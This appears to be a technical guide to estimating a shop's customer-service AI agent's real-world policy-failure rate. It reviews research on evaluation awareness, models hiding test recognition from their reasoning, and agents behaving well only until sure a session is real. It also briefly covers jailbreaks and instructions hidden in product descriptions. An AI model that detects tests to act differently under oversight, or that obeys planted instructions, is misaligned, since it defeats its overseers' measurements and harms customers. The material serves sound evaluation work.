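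An equivalent method weights each test session by its group's real share divided by the group's share of the tests. Each dispute then counts 2.3 times and each order question 0.7 times. The last row has no test sessions to weight, and its divisor is zero. Some software may rescale the other weights to add up to 100%, which hides this problem. The result would be 2.7%, which assumes that the untested types fail at the average rate of the tested ones.

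Groups with few tests cause a milder version of the problem. If the shop had run only 20 disputes and found no breach, the true breach rate for disputes could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, which could add 3.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Reweighting also can't correct for differences within a group. If the disputes in the tests all concern late parcels while many real ones concern counterfeit goods, giving the late-parcel disputes more weight doesn't help.

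### People who choose the agent's inputs

All these calculations assume that the frequency of each kind of request stays stable, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the agent fail and then repeats them. Suppose some wording makes the agent refund any order, and ordinary customers would use it once in a million sessions. That wording contributes almost nothing to the measured failure rate. If somebody posts it on a forum and 6% of the next month's sessions use it, the agent breaches policy in at least 6% of sessions. The agent has not changed, and the earlier estimate was accurate for the earlier customers.

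*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) discusses this problem for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model do what its developers trained it not to do. It describes jailbreaks as rare and especially hard to predict, yet available to anyone with access to the system. Attackers can also adapt to the model's replies. The paper cites a method that escalates gradually over a conversation and succeeded in 56% of attempts against GPT-4. Newer models may resist that method, but its success rate is little evidence of how well the next method will work.

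The Good-Turing estimate can't be relied on here, because an attacker's next message doesn't come from the same source as the logs. Adding known attacks to the tests helps only against those attacks and close variants. The shop needs safeguards that work whatever the customer writes, such as the code that blocks second refunds and a cap on the total amount the agent can refund in a day. It should also exclude deliberate attacks from the 5% claim or add an assumption about how common successful attacks will be, because each additional 1% of sessions with a successful attack raises the failure rate by about one percentage point. Sellers could also attack the agent by hiding instructions to it in a product description.

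### Whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks

The unknown rate f_u is hard to estimate from tests because the shop's agent may be less safe in new situations than in tested ones, even if it seems competent in both. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do them. They attribute this partly to safety itself, because how to do a task safely can depend on the task's details in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

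They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. The state of a system at each step depends linearly on its previous state, the agent's action and a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation. For every Q, control theory gives two optimal rules for choosing actions, each of which is also a matrix. The unsafe rule, K_unsafe(Q), gives the best average result, while the safe rule, K_safe(Q), gives the best result against the worst disturbance of limited total size.

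The proof compares the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings. A mapping's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If it is high, two similar tasks may require very different actions, which makes it harder to infer one from the other. Under certain technical conditions:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

‖A‖ measures how strongly one state carries over to the next, ‖B‖ how strongly actions affect the state, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how lightly actions are penalized. The factor α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the directions in which these three effects are strongest align. In one set of simulations, the researchers used α = 0.9, ‖B‖ = 0.5 and ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1. With ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe mapping's constant must be at least 4.9 times the other mapping's. With ‖A‖ = 0.35, the multiplier is 0.69, which is below 1, so the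 theorem doesn't establish that the safe mapping is more sensitive. In the simulations, however, the safe mapping's estimated constant was consistently higher, even when the technical conditions didn't hold.

The experiments compare students that learned by imitating a safe teacher with students that imitated one who ignored safety:

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
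|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | not applicable | 1,266 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | not applicable | 14 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 25 |
| Customer-records software | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer-records software | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

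The errors for the linear system and the quadcopter are scaled squared differences from the teacher's output. For the customer-records software, they are the share of actions that differed from the teacher's.

The last setting is closest to the shop's. A Llama model with one billion parameters imitated GPT-5.2 on 24 tasks, such as creating a customer account, and then attempted six new ones. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as telling the user before saving personal details and warning before entering a telephone number with too many or too few digits. The student never saw the rules and had to infer them from the examples.

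Many of these errors may be harmless, because the student's action had to match the teacher's character for character. A correct warning in different words counted as an error. Only the safe teacher had to give such warnings, which may explain part of the difference. The shop's agent also has its policy in its instructions, while this small model had only examples. Slutzky and colleagues note that they studied only imitation learning. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate the shop's f_u, but they do undermine the inference that an agent which handles an unfamiliar task competently will also handle it safely.

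Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young reach a related conclusion by argument. They mainly criticise the practice of asking a language model how it would behave and treating the answers as evidence about agents built on it. This practice relies on the assumptions that the model's answers also hold for an agent with tools and that behaviour in one situation is a guide to behaviour in another. The shop largely avoids the first assumption by testing the complete agent, but still needs the second.

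They accept that a few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, since a car behaves similarly in most situations. A tester can't assume this of an agent with complex behaviour, and so needs evidence from a large variety of situations. The relevant situations are all those in which someone might deploy the agent and it could cause harm, which excludes very few. Even a few serious deviations may make an agent unsafe overall. They conclude that present evidence doesn't justify claims about broad tendencies such as safety.

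### How far dense sampling answers the problem

The shop could reply that it doesn't need to generalise from one situation to another. If it tests a large random sample of real requests, the failure rate in the sample is an estimate of the failure rate in further requests from the same source. This holds even if the agent behaves completely differently in two nearly identical sessions.

The reply is right about the average, and the experiments of Slutzky and colleagues fit it. The safe student's 16.5% error on training tasks was a poor guide to its error on new ones, but the researchers could measure the error on tasks they had held back, and with enough of these they could estimate it as precisely as they liked. The shop's claim is also much narrower than those Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise, since it concerns one agent, one policy and three months of ordinary customers.

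Dense sampling helps less in predicting what happens between the sampled points. The linear experiment used 80,000 tasks, 80% of them for training, and the error on new tasks was still about 90 times higher with the safe teacher. Even this many tasks are sparse when each is a 10 × 10 matrix. The Lipschitz constant suggests why more data may not be enough. If the safe action can change five times as fast from task to task, examples have to be five times as close together to keep the same accuracy. That takes 25 times as many examples when tasks vary in two independent ways, and nearly 10 million times as many when they vary in ten.

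The shop therefore can't use a dense sample to fill in f_u for types outside the logs or for requests that become common only after launch. The sample is equally uninformative about attackers. It also doesn't address the problem of a few serious deviations, because a failure rate gives equal weight to a mistaken £20 refund and the disclosure of a customer's address. The shop needs targeted tests of situations where serious breaches are possible, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend.

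They also propose checking such tests on models known to have the dangerous tendency. The shop could give one copy of its agent a secret instruction to disclose addresses to anyone who claims to be a relative, then see whether the tests detect it. This is worth doing because planted faults can go undetected, as some did in the study by Tuan and Sanyal.

The shop can also lose the benefit of random sampling by reusing its tests. If it reads the 400 breaches, rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent them and runs the same 20,000 sessions again, those sessions have become training tasks. The agent may now breach policy in only 0.5% of them but still in 2% of new ones. To measure the repaired agent, the shop has to draw new requests from the logs, excluding any it used for the repair.

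## Finding out whether the agent behaves differently because it recognises a test

Drawing new requests from the logs doesn't help if the agent follows the policy more carefully whenever a session looks like a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that somebody is testing it. The term covers several things that don't always occur together, so the shop needs to know which of them a published figure describes.

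### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

The inference from test to deployment fails only if the agent acts differently because it recognises the test. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, and it may mention the test in its reasoning (the text that many models write before they answer), but neither makes the test result misleading. If an agent recognises every test but treats simulated customers exactly as it treats real ones, the shop still gets an accurate failure rate.

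Let r be the share of test sessions that the agent takes for tests, and q the share of real sessions that it wrongly takes for tests. Suppose it breaches policy at rate b in sessions it takes for tests and at rate a in all others, and nothing else differs between the stand-in and deployment. Then:

real failure rate − test failure rate = (r − q) × (a − b)

For example, if r is 60%, q is 5%, b is 1% and a is 3.5%, the agent fails in 2.0% of test sessions and about 3.4% of real ones.

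The shop most wants to know a − b, but it can't measure this before launch because it has no real sessions in which to observe the agent. Testers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or search its reasoning for remarks about testing, so developers usually publish figures from these checks instead.

The recognition rate still limits how misleading a test can be. In the worst case, the agent never breaches policy in a session that it recognises as a test, so all the shop's 400 breaches come from the other sessions. The failure rate in those is 2.0% / (1 − r):

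| Share of test sessions recognised | Highest possible failure rate in real sessions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 98% | 100% |

Leaving aside other errors, the shop's claim holds if the agent recognises fewer than 60% of the tests. This calculation assumes that the recognised sessions were no easier or harder than the rest, and that the agent treats an unrecognised test as it would a real session. The second assumption would be false for an agent that behaves well until it is certain it is dealing with a real customer.

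### OpenAI's measurements on GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real ChatGPT conversations, deployment simulation and traditional tests. In separate calls, GPT-5.2 classified each complete transcript as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, which looks for harmful or deceptive tendencies. Another searched for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how overseers or graders will judge the response.

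| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
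| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because the last four are tests of ability and the monitor looked only for remarks about alignment tests. In the tests for scheming, the detector identified almost every transcript as a test, but the model mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them. Searching only the model's reasoning would therefore have greatly understated how often it could recognise a test.

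The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2, used as its own detector, labelled 5.12% of simulated and 5.38% of real conversations as tests, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart. But it was looking for tests in general, and a detector trained to recognise replayed conversations might do better. Using GPT-5.2 as the detector shows what this model can recognise when asked, but not whether it recognised anything while it was answering, or what a more capable model would recognise. GPT-5.2 also continued its own earlier conversations in the simulation, whereas an unreleased model would continue another model's and might recognise that the earlier replies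 weren't its own.

The figures describe chat conversations, and Williams and colleagues excluded coding sessions, business customers and conversations with file attachments. The shop's agent, by contrast, reads about 20 tool responses per session, and any of them might reveal that the order system is a simulation. In OpenAI's experiment with simulated tools, a discriminator could hardly distinguish the best simulated coding runs from real ones, but that result also measures recognition, not whether the agent behaves differently.

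Williams and colleagues report that the model's stated awareness of being tested and its metagaming appeared to influence its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. A judge inferred this influence from the model's reasoning, and nobody reran the same conversations with the awareness removed to check it.

### What more realistic scenarios changed in Petri

Testers who have no real conversations to replay can try to make invented ones more convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two such changes to its testing toolbox, which uses a model called the auditor to act out the scenario. The first is a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if one seems implausible. The tested model sees only the approved version.

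For the second change, the developers rewrote the scenario instructions by hand. They added specific names, places and background, so the auditor had less to invent. They also removed wording that stressed a lack of oversight, made opportunities for misconduct subtler, and introduced them later.

They tried both changes on ten models. On Claude models, the median reduction in stated awareness was 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These reductions are relative, so with both changes, stated awareness was still slightly more than half its original rate.

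Anthropic expects silent recognition of tests to fall too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. The developers had revised the scenarios by checking whether models mentioned being tested, which could also favour scenarios in which a model recognises the test without mentioning it.

Misaligned behaviour stayed at broadly similar rates for most of the models, but this does not establish that awareness had little effect on conduct. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes, and the transcripts suggested that they had simply missed the subtler opportunities. Those missed opportunities would lower the measured misbehaviour, which could have hidden any increase caused by halving the effect of awareness.

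Some cues that reveal a test can't be removed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates awareness caused by the environment, such as odd tool responses, from awareness caused by the task itself. A model may reasonably suspect a test when it is given a high-stakes job that nobody yet gives to models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, open-weight models' awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

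Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. The company withheld full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model clearly recognised them as tests, according to a passage of the system card that Willison quotes.

This is easier for the shop, because refunds and late parcels are ordinary tasks. It can remove most of the environmental cues from its tests by copying the format of real order numbers and starting sessions with real customers' messages from its logs. A request for a stranger's address will still look suspicious, but it would also look suspicious coming from a real customer.

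### Recognition without a word in the reasoning

A model can mention being tested less often even as it recognises more tests, so reading only its reasoning can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the UK institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after a session, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of sessions in which the model said unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

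Researchers have therefore tried to detect recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six open-weight models using a *probe*, a simple formula that turns activations into a score. They built it from pairs of prompts, one stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from real conversations better than chance in every model. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no statement suggesting that it was aware of being tested. The probe's scores hardly correlated with the presence of such statements, with a coefficient below 0.19 at every layer.

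This is weaker evidence of silent recognition than it looks, because benchmark questions differ from real conversations in many ways, and a probe may separate the two by those differences even if the model hasn't recognised any of the questions as a test. To check a probe properly, a researcher needs to know which individual prompts the model recognised as tests.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply that knowledge with a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study:

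1. They fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
2. Further training removed most talk of evaluation and of the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.
3. The researchers then tested whether methods that read the activations could predict the symbol before it appeared.

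How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers when they said nothing about testing and in 94.3% when the instructions described the session as an evaluation. Telling the model that the session was *not* an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset where they tried it. Calling the session "deployment" had much less effect, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the rate stayed at 98.3%.

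None of the three families of detection methods worked reliably. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it would rank a recognised prompt above an unrecognised one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best version from each family reached a median between 0.63 and 0.72 over four datasets, and all three scored close to 0.5 on one dataset. These scores are inflated because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results.

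The symbol is a trained substitute for recognition, and the model may produce it partly because it is following the wording of the instructions. The symbol hardly ever appeared in tasks with tools, even when the instructions announced an evaluation. The experiment therefore gives the shop little reason to trust a probe on its agent.

An agent can also behave differently in a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to computer code more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled the models' reasoning until a monitor found no mention of evaluation. The models' behaviour still differed between test and deployment, by 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in the other. Because these models were deliberately trained to behave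 this way, the result shows that models can adapt to tests without saying so, but not how common this is.

### Experiments that change what the model believes

The best way to estimate a − b is to keep the task the same and change whether the model takes it for a test. Researchers have done this by telling the model that it is or isn't being tested, editing its reasoning, or altering its activations.

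The simplest method is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, repeated one experiment with a note at the top of every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Stated awareness of being tested rose, and the bias fell greatly. The shop should worry about this effect, although an explicit note may change behaviour much more than a vague suspicion would. The note also tells the model that somebody is examining its behaviour, which alone could make it more careful.

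Editing the reasoning gives more control. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes remarks in a model's reasoning that the user is testing its ability from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning contained remarks about ability. The researchers then inserted remarks of these kinds into reasoning that had contained neither, and 10 of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the predicted direction.

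Awareness can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* likewise warns that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences. If the shop's agent grants a forbidden refund because it thinks it is being tested on using the refund tool correctly, the test overstates its failure rate. The average effect could be zero even if awareness makes the agent too lenient in some sessions and too strict in others.

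Most published results suggest that agents behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed evaluation awareness and less common when they injected it.

*Steering* means adding or suppressing a chosen pattern in a model's activations while it works. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator.

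The passage on Opus 4.6 quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives two interpretations. The model may behave worse in deployment than in tests, or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with a real request. Suppose the shop's agent refuses to disclose an address because the customer's story sounds made up. Suppressing that suspicion in a test would remove a safeguard that the agent still has in deployment, so the test would overestimate the failure rate in deployment.

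Steering can also change more than the researchers intended. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine ways of steering Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. One of them reduced harmful behaviour both when it raised awareness and when it lowered it, so the change in behaviour can't simply have been due to the change in awareness. A tester who had steered in only one direction could not have noticed this.

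Observational figures are even harder to interpret, because an obviously dangerous task may make a model both suspect a test and act more cautiously. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of the others. In one episode, the model reasoned that the environment was simulated and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

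A model can recognise a test without behaving very differently in it. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Reacting to cues and acting strategically

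An agent might behave better in tests than in deployment for two different reasons. It may have learned to associate exam-like wording or polished messages with careful answers. Or it may have an aim its developers would not approve of, and behave well in tests so that they will deploy it.

If an agent only reacts to cues that it is being tested, testers can find and remove them. The agent won't search for new cues, and some tests will lack the original ones by accident, so its worse behaviour should appear somewhere in the results. A strategic agent may look for any remaining differences between tests and deployment, and it can keep behaving well when it isn't sure whether it is being tested.

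Much of the current evidence is consistent with models reacting to cues. OpenAI's detector relied on format. The symbol in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment appeared mainly on prompts that resembled exam questions, and less often on safety tests, where the original model had sometimes remarked on the user's intentions. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b with patterns related to sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with patterns related to scheming. Fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic also made them better at detecting signs of a test. A model may therefore notice tests because its training rewarded it for working out what people expect, without having any plan of its own.

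The distinction isn't always clear. Training could produce simple habits that together have the same effect as a strategy, without any reasoning about tests. A result for one model also doesn't carry over to the next. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a study in which stated awareness nearly doubled between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1, which differ only by about three more weeks of one kind of training.

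### Measuring the effect on the shop's agent

The shop can first measure how well the agent's model distinguishes simulated sessions from real ones. In a separate call, the shop gives the model the customer's messages and the tool responses from 500 simulated sessions and 500 sessions in the staff's logs, and asks which are tests. It leaves out the replies, because staff wrote them in one set and the agent in the other. The model's reasons will show the shop which cues to remove from the simulation.

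Then the shop can estimate the effect on conduct:

1. Choose 3,000 customer briefs and run each in the stand-in with no note about testing.
2. Run them again with an instruction that the session is a test and no money will move.
3. Run them a third time with an instruction that the session is not a test. The results of Donnelly and colleagues suggest that this wording will work better than calling the session "deployment".
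4. Add a fourth run with an instruction that a manager may review the session. If this has the same effect as the test note, the agent is probably responding to oversight in general.

Suppose the agent breaches policy in 60 sessions with no note (2.0%), 30 with the note that the session is a test (1.0%) and 90 with the note that it is not a test (3.0%). The breach rate is then 1.0 percentage point higher with the "not a test" note than with no note, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.8 points if the runs are treated as independent. The shop should therefore start from 3.0% instead of 2.0%, which leaves 2 points below the ceiling to cover all other errors.

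If the notes make no difference, the agent may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may not have believed the notes. The shop can check which by asking the model afterwards, in a separate call, whether each session was a test.

The shop can also raise q in the formula by making deployment more like the tests. If the agent is more careful when it expects a review, the shop can tell it in every session that staff may read the conversation, and have staff read a sample so that this is true. This should work for an agent that reacts to cues, but a strategic agent could still look for evidence that a particular session has real consequences.

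### Why a harmless test differs from a useful deployment

Such evidence may exist even in a very realistic test. The argument, which safety researchers call the *safe-to-dangerous shift*, runs as follows:

1. Testers who don't yet trust an agent have to prevent it from doing serious harm during the test.
2. A useful deployment has to give the agent some power to affect the world, and therefore some power to do harm.
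3. So at least one real difference remains between the test and the deployment, however realistic the names, messages and web pages are.
4. A capable agent that wanted to misbehave could look for signs of this difference. It wouldn't need to classify every session correctly. It could behave well in general and misbehave only in a situation that no tester could have created safely.

The difference between a simulation and the real world helps the agent recognise a test only if it affects something the agent can observe. If the simulated payment service returns exactly the text that the real one would, the agent can't tell from a single refund whether money moved. The shop's agent has only a few tools, so it has few ways to investigate. It might learn something if a customer returns the next day and quotes a bank reference. An agent with internet access could post a message on a public site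 and check whether strangers reply. Each additional tool gives the agent more ways to detect a test and to do harm.

The same problem affects attempts to measure awareness. To learn whether an untrusted agent can tell tests from deployment, testers would have to observe it in deployment before they had decided whether to allow that. They could build a pretend deployment instead, but that would also be a test, so an agent that classified it as one would be right.

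Testers could make the pretend deployment easier to tell from a test than the real deployment is. If the agent couldn't recognise the pretend deployment, it should also fail to recognise the real one. But testers would need to know how hard the real one is to recognise, and a single signal they overlooked could make it trivial. For example, the test sessions might all carry dates from this year, so an agent that saw a date from next year could be sure it was in use.

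### Using trusted people to set an upper bound

A 2026 proposal uses trusted people in place of the untrusted model, so that the model doesn't have to be given dangerous powers. A red team, whose job is to find weaknesses, gets access to several environments. Some are harmless tests, while others are dangerous in the way a deployment is, with working code tools, a computing cluster and the open internet. The team explores each environment and tries to work out which kind it is. If the team can't tell, a model with no more than human ability probably can't either.

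The conclusion assumes that the team is at least as good at the task as the model and that its environments resemble the ones the model will encounter. Language models can infer a surprising amount about the origin of a text from small details, so people alone might miss signals that a model would find. The proposal therefore adds a classifier, a language model that developers fine-tune on labelled transcripts of the team's sessions. The model takes no actions during this training, so it can do no harm.

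Paying experts to explore many environments is expensive, so testers should first try cheaper checks:

| Check | What it can miss | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the opening prompts alone | Anything the agent learns by acting | None |
| Train it on transcripts from a model already in use | Signals that this model didn't look for | Slight |
| Have a human red team explore the environments | Signals that only a model would think to look for | Low, but the cost is high |

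The last row shows what the proposers consider the main gap in their argument. The classifier examines transcripts only after people have chosen every action. A model that noticed something odd could use its next action to investigate, which the red team might never think to do.

Another objection to comparing people with models is that people notice how long a response takes, while a model sees only text. The proposers consider this harmless because timing gives the red team an extra clue, so the result is more convincing if the team still can't tell the environments apart. One critic replied that a capable model could read system clocks and logs anyway. The same critic asked why testers couldn't instruct released models to try hard to tell tests from deployment, which would strengthen the second check in the table with little extra work.

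A more serious objection is that an agent might need only one opportunity to cause harm. Among a billion real sessions, a few may contain details that nobody could plausibly fake, and a much smaller number of tests can't show how strongly those sessions will convince the agent that they are real.

The proposers accept that their method can't rule out scheming. The method is meant for models up to roughly the level of human experts. It addresses only misbehaviour that depends on telling a safe environment from a dangerous one, so a model that misbehaved at random would pass the check.

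How much this matters to the shop depends on the claim. To raise the overall failure rate from 2.0% to 5%, the agent would have to recognise about 3.1% of real sessions as real and breach policy in every one. Signs of a real session that are this common should turn up when the shop compares its logs with its test transcripts. A single session that the agent recognises as real would be enough to disprove a claim that it will never empty the shop's account, and no practical number of tests could rule that out. The cap on daily refunds is better protection against this, because it limits the loss whether or not the agent recognises a session as real.

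## Estimating the failure rate in deployment and checking it after release

The shop's agent breached policy 2 percentage points more often with people than with simulated customers, and 1 point more often when told that the session was not a test. Adding both differences to the shop's 2.0% estimate gives 5.0%, but the two effects may overlap, since a person who argues at length also makes a session look less like a test. The shop can measure the combined effect directly by letting the agent serve a few hundred real customers under supervision. These sessions are too few for a precise estimate on their own, but the shop can combine them with the 20,000 sessions from the stand-in.

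### Correcting many simulated sessions with a few real ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply it to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their simulator supplies the predictions and trials on a real robot arm supply the measurements. For each real trial they also run a matching simulated one. In terms of failure rates, their estimate is:

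real failure rate ≈ failure rate in the many simulated sessions + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

A result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The second term, called the rectifier, measures the simulator's error on the pairs. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong, though a poor simulator makes it less precise.

For its pilot, the shop picks 400 real sessions at random from the types that its tests cover. The agent talks to the real customer and uses the real tools, but an employee must approve every refund and message before it goes out. If the agent attempts a breach, the employee stops it and the session counts as a failure. The shop then reruns each session in the simulated environment, using a simulated customer with the same request and order records copied from just before the real session.

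| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Breach in both sessions | 6 |
| Breach only in the real session | 8 |
| Breach only in the stand-in | 2 |
| No breach in either | 384 |

The shop can now correct its estimate:

1. The agent failed in 14 of the 400 real sessions (3.5%) and in 8 of the matching simulated ones (2.0%).
2. The rectifier is (8 − 2) / 400, or 1.5 percentage points.
3. Adding it to the 2.0% from the 20,000 sessions gives 3.5%.
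4. The difference between real and simulated results is +1 in eight pairs, −1 in two and 0 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.0248. The variance of a single simulated result is 0.0196. The standard error is √(0.0248/400 + 0.0196/20,000), or 0.79 points, which gives a 95% margin of 1.6 points either way.

The pilot alone would also give an estimate of 3.5%, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The two estimates agree because the agent failed at the same rate in simulation on the 400 pilot cases as on the 20,000. If it had failed in only six of the 400 simulated pilot runs, the pilot cases would have been slightly easier than usual, and the corrected estimate would have been 4.0%.

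The interval runs from 1.9% to 5.1%, so the shop has not established its claim that the failure rate is under 5%. The interval also covers only the tested types of session. Unseen types make up 2% of sessions, and if the agent fails in all of them, the upper end rises to about 7.0%.

A larger pilot would not solve this, because the unseen types could bring the total to 5.4% even if the shop knew the 3.5% exactly. The shop has to make the agent fail less often or shrink the unseen share. If software cut the unseen share to 0.5% by passing unfamiliar requests to staff, about 950 pairs in the same proportions would be enough.

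Because the shop cares only about the upper end, it can legitimately use a one-sided 95% limit if it chooses to do so before the pilot, but not after seeing the 5.1%. For the covered types, that limit is 4.8%, just under the ceiling. Including the unseen types raises it to 6.7%, which is over the ceiling.

### When simulated sessions add information

The simulated sessions reduced the margin only from 1.8 to 1.6 points. The shop would have needed about 540 real sessions to get the same precision without simulation, so simulating saved roughly a quarter of the work. Running more simulations would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 400 pairs. The margin would be 1.7 points with 2,000 simulated sessions instead of 20,000, and still 1.5 points with infinitely many.

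It matters more whether the same cases fail in both real and simulated sessions. Suppose the agent had again failed in 14 real and 8 simulated sessions, but never in the same case. The estimated failure rate would still be 3.5%, but the margin of error would grow to 2.3 percentage points, and the shop would do better to ignore the simulated sessions.

Badithela and colleagues observed both situations. In their tests, a robot arm had to pick up and put down about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and they used 60 pairs of real and simulated scores at a time. For one control program, the scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the hardware trials. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position for the second program, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit.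 The simulated scores distinguished hard positions from easy ones, but didn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. The correlation in the shop's pilot is about 0.56.

They also made the simulator more informative by running 20 simulations from slightly different starting positions for each real trial and averaging the scores, since a single run depends partly on chance. The shop could likewise run each pilot case 20 times in the stand-in and use the share of runs with a breach as its prediction.

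The correction relies on some conditions of its own:

- The pilot sessions must be a random sample of the cases that the shop wants to make a claim about. Customers who volunteer for a new service may be more patient than others.
- The shop must score both halves of each pair in the same way, and correctly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, stresses that a simulated evaluation inherits the errors of the model that judges the outcome as well as those of the simulator, and that both require paired checks against reality.
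- The margins above are approximations that work poorly with so few failures. An exact interval for the pilot alone would reach about 5.8%. Badithela and colleagues use a method that remains valid for small samples.
- The rectifier belongs to one version of the agent. A new version may fail in different places, where the stand-in may be more or less accurate.

When a supervising employee stops a breach, the shop can't observe what the agent would have done next. An agent that detects the supervision may also act more carefully than it will after launch.

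### What a count of zero is worth

The shop may have no failure count to correct for its worst failures, such as disclosing a customer's address to a stranger, because none occurred in the 20,000 simulated sessions or the 400 real ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the rate is at most 3/n at 95% confidence.

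| Evidence without a severe failure | Upper limit at 95% | Severe failures in 10,000 sessions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sessions in the stand-in | 0.015% | 1.5 |
| 400 real sessions | 0.75% | 75 |

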